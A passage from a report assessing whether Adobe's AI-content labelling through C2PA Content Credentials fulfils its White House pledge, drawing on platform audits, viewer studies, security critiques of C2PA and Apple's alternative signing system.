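| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on 8 platforms | One platform disclosed that it was synthetic; all 8 removed the credential | None |
| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on 5 platforms | 169 posts correctly labelled (33%) | No separate result |
| Indicator, March 2026 | More than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, on 5 platforms | From 14% of images on Instagram to 67% of content on LinkedIn and Pinterest | None |

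YouTube was the only platform that disclosed that the Post's video wasn't authentic. Its label read "Altered or synthetic content", did not mention AI, and appeared in a description that viewers had to click to open. The test is weak evidence because it used a single clip. It was also less fair to Meta and Pinterest, which had promised to label AI images but not video, than to TikTok and LinkedIn, which had both said they would use Content Credentials to label AI video.

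Indicator's first audit is harder to dismiss because it found that Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own AI tools, where neither could blame another firm's metadata. TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its in-app tool. Pinterest did best of the five but labelled only 55%.

By March 2026 every platform except Instagram had improved. YouTube labelled about half of the AI content and TikTok about a third. Whether a file was labelled depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform.

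IPTC traced some of the gaps in labelling to mismatched metadata. LinkedIn read C2PA records but apparently ignored an older metadata field that Meta uses to mark AI images, while Instagram apparently did the reverse. Pinterest read both but missed Google's C2PA records, which are more complex than OpenAI's. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI. IPTC recommends that AI companies use both kinds of metadata to give their labels the best chance of appearing.

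The OpenAI result is the most encouraging for Adobe, because Firefly also uses C2PA records. But Google's trouble on Pinterest suggests that following the standard is not enough if a platform supports only part of it. According to IPTC, a Firefly image with only a C2PA record would have had no label on Instagram in March. This is hard to reconcile with the photographer's complaint in November that Instagram had labelled clients' pictures as AI-generated. Instagram may have changed its system since the audit, or Adobe's files may also contain the older field.

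Indicator and the Post uploaded files themselves. *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality* (2025) instead examined AI content already circulating. On TikTok, 58% of it had no label in the first collection and 41% in the second. On Instagram, only three of 13 posts with AI imagery had a label. Only one label seemed to come from the platform rather than from the person posting. If that is typical, viewers were relying on creators' honesty much more than on provenance records.

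The same researchers found that labels were often out of sight. The browser version of Instagram showed none, and users of Meta's apps often had to expand a post's description to see one.

### Changes during 2026

YouTube has since made its labels more prominent. The Washington Times (2026) reported in May that YouTube would start detecting AI use and labelling videos whose creators had not disclosed it. The labels appear above the description on long videos and over the picture on Shorts, according to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*. Creators can dispute a label unless they used YouTube's own AI tools or C2PA metadata in the file confirms that the video is entirely AI-generated.

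YouTube says that credentials trigger a disclosure when they indicate that AI made the entire video. A fully generated Firefly video uploaded with its credential intact should therefore get a label that the creator cannot remove, but a few Firefly clips cut into ordinary footage may not trigger one.

According to C2PA, TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated by July 2026, when it joined the C2PA steering committee. TikTok used Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and creators' disclosures to label them. C2PA did not say how much AI content TikTok had missed.

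Instagram still had problems with its labels in September. gen-ai.news' *Instagram's AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) described labels on photographs that users had edited with an ordinary background remover, while some AI-generated images had none. Wrongly labeled photographs are a particular problem for Adobe because many of its customers make small edits to real photographs.

*DHS Confirms AI Video Use*, a Particle.news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, is one of the few accounts to name Adobe. It reports that the US Department of Homeland Security used AI video generators from Google and Adobe to make material for the public. According to the summary, labels from Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative went mainly on fully AI-generated content, and platforms such as X could remove them or fail to show them. The account is second-hand and gives no figures, but a citizen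 might reasonably expect a label on such material.

### Whether people notice and understand labels

Viewers can miss a label even when a platform displays it. In *Signals of Provenance* (2025), researchers asked sighted and blind people how they worked out whether online media came from AI. One participant found a title and hashtag impossible to miss. Another became absorbed in a video and looked at the information around it only afterwards. Screen reader users had to listen to the description and the video's sound at the same time. Some participants turned to the comments, where one found that nobody could agree.

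Content Credentials offer more detail than a short label, and people can misread the detail. *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023) reports an online experiment in which 595 people in the US and UK saw social media content with provenance information, such as who made an image and when it was edited. The information often lowered trust, and it made people doubt deceptive media, especially when they learned that a picture was assembled from several others.

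The designers of such a system want people to trust deceptive pictures less. But participants in the experiment confused the credibility of the record with the credibility of the picture. A valid record can identify who signed a file, though the signer may still be lying about what it shows. The experiment took place before Adobe signed the pledge and dealt with editing history in general, so it cannot settle how people respond to a Firefly label today.

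Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo found that labelling content as AI-generated effectively informed people that it was fake, according to The Washington Post. This suggests that Adobe's difficulty lies more in getting people to see its labels than in whether labels can inform them.

### Expert views of C2PA

Most experts who have assessed this kind of labelling discuss C2PA rather than Adobe. The most detailed case in its favour comes from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition. Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), in *Media Integrity and Authentication*, accept that no method is foolproof. People can remove or forge provenance records, watermarks and fingerprints, and attackers can make real footage look synthetic or synthetic footage look real. But Young and colleagues conclude that a signed record linked to an invisible watermark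 can, under defined conditions, let people verify a file's origin with high confidence. They recommend that makers of AI tools use both where possible.

Microsoft's researchers value fingerprints much less than watermarks. They consider fingerprints useful for investigators checking matches by hand, but not for giving the public confident answers. Adobe appears to use fingerprints but may not watermark Firefly's images, in which case it lacks the backup the researchers value most.

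Young and colleagues' position on visible labels is closer to Adobe's present practice. They warn that people can easily remove or forge a mark on the picture, and that viewers who take it at face value may not check the signed record. They still want social media platforms to display validated C2PA information by default. The Decoder says it is unclear whether Microsoft will follow its own recommendations.

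Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) are far more critical in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, which they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of C2PA. Most of the team work at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, and one works at the NSA, which had co-published an information sheet on Content Credentials a year earlier. They conclude that C2PA's specifications fail to achieve their own security goals. They call C2PA a promising idea, but advise against relying on it yet for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence.

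Some of their criticism is specifically about Adobe. Adobe's Inspect tool reported a camera's signature as valid more than six months after the manufacturer had revoked the certificate behind it, while another checking tool rejected the same file. Inspect also failed to validate an image from an Arizona government pilot a year after the image had passed, although nobody had changed the file. They also cite an Adobe promotional video as publicity that overstates what the technology can do.

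Much of this matters more for proving that a photograph is real than for labelling Firefly's output. Someone trying to deceive the public has more reason to pass off an AI image as a photograph than to forge an Adobe label saying that AI made it. But Golaszewski and colleagues also found that checking tools could disagree about whether an image was AI-generated. Conflicting answers help a user little more than no answer, and the pledge included providing tools for checking a company's own content.

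Britain's Government Communications nevertheless began a trial of Content Credentials on official material in October 2026. It pointed the public to Adobe's Inspect tool to check who had made the material and whether anyone had used AI. This endorsed both C2PA and an Adobe product, but before the trial had produced any results. Poynter published a more modest defence, comparing credentials to a nutrition label because they help people understand what is in an image but do not prove that it is true.

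### Apple's separate system

Apple signed the White House commitments in July 2024, and in September 2026 it chose a method other than C2PA for photographs. Its Reference Image feature, on the iPhone 18 Pro, signs the camera sensor's data when someone takes a picture. Apple (2026) argued that C2PA-based systems attach their metadata after capture, so a failure at any later point in the editing chain can compromise the record without the viewer being able to tell. It also warned that such records can endanger photographers by tying a picture to a device or a person.

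This criticism concerns C2PA as a way to authenticate photographs, so it has little bearing on Firefly images, which are not taken with a camera. For AI-made images, Apple plans to support SynthID, Google's watermarking system. Apple did not announce that iPhones would display the Content Credentials that Adobe attaches, a step that would have shown them to a very large audience.

Sam Gregory, who runs the human rights group WITNESS, welcomed Apple's Reference Image feature in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* (2026). WITNESS has argued for more than a decade that cameras should help people prove that footage is real. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers had questioned how much the signature proves and how far the feature's promise of anonymity depends on Apple's cloud.

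### Two readings of the pledge

Read literally, the pledge required Adobe to develop and deploy a mechanism for labeling content from its own systems. Wang and colleagues in effect applied this test when they gave Adobe 100% for provenance. Firefly's automatic credentials meet the requirement, though it is uncertain whether they are "robust".

In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman similarly judged in 2024 that most companies were technically meeting most of their commitments but often implementing them weakly. Grant Fergusson of EPIC, a digital policy group, said that companies had put together the "trappings" of responsible AI without much follow-through. Neither was discussing Adobe or its labels.

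The other reading starts from the purpose of the promise, which was to let users know when content is AI-generated. The Washington Post came close to this reading when it quoted the promise as worded in the White House fact sheet and then tested what users could see. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's AI Transparency Act, went further. He told Indicator that its second audit confirmed that voluntary commitments by the companies tested, which did not include Adobe, "cannot be taken seriously".

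Few outside experts have judged Adobe itself. MIT Technology Review's 2024 review of the commitments covered only the first seven companies to sign. Apart from the 2025 assessment, the most pointed findings about Adobe come from Golaszewski and colleagues, who tested the security of C2PA rather than whether Adobe had kept its pledge.

In response to the poor audit results, Adobe says the labels exist but platforms do not show them. Andy Parsons, who leads its content authenticity work, conceded to Indicator in 2025 that "display on platforms is inconsistent". Parsons said many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally, and expected more of them to display it in the coming months. Indicator's second audit partly supported this prediction, since four of the five platforms had improved.

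That answer is fair but incomplete. Adobe cannot make Instagram display a label, and the pledge did not require Adobe to do so. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, also holds the platforms responsible, saying they have the talent to implement C2PA "tomorrow" and lack only the will.

But Adobe's partners own several of the platforms. Google owns YouTube, Meta owns Instagram and Facebook, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn. All three also signed the pledge and sit on the C2PA steering committee. The signatories therefore controlled both the tools that attached the labels and many of the places where people would look for them. If users still could not tell whether content was AI-generated, the signatories as a group had failed to deliver what the White House told the public to expect.

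Adobe is less responsible for that failure than Google or Meta, because it has no comparable social network and its committee seat does not let it control what other members display. The signed text did not require even Meta to label Firefly images, since each company's promise covered content from its own systems. Meta came much closer to a breach by failing to label images from its own generator.

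Adobe decides what goes into its own files, however. It could give every Firefly image an invisible watermark and commit to keeping a copy of the record. It could also put a visible mark on every image instead of leaving that to users. Without a visible mark, most viewers will see no sign that an image came from AI when a platform drops the metadata and adds no label of its own.

Young and colleagues explain that, from January 2027, California will require large platforms to detect provenance data that follows a recognised standard, keep it where technically feasible, and tell users when it reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content. Running an audit like Indicator's on Firefly files after that date would be a good test of Adobe's claim that the weak point is display.
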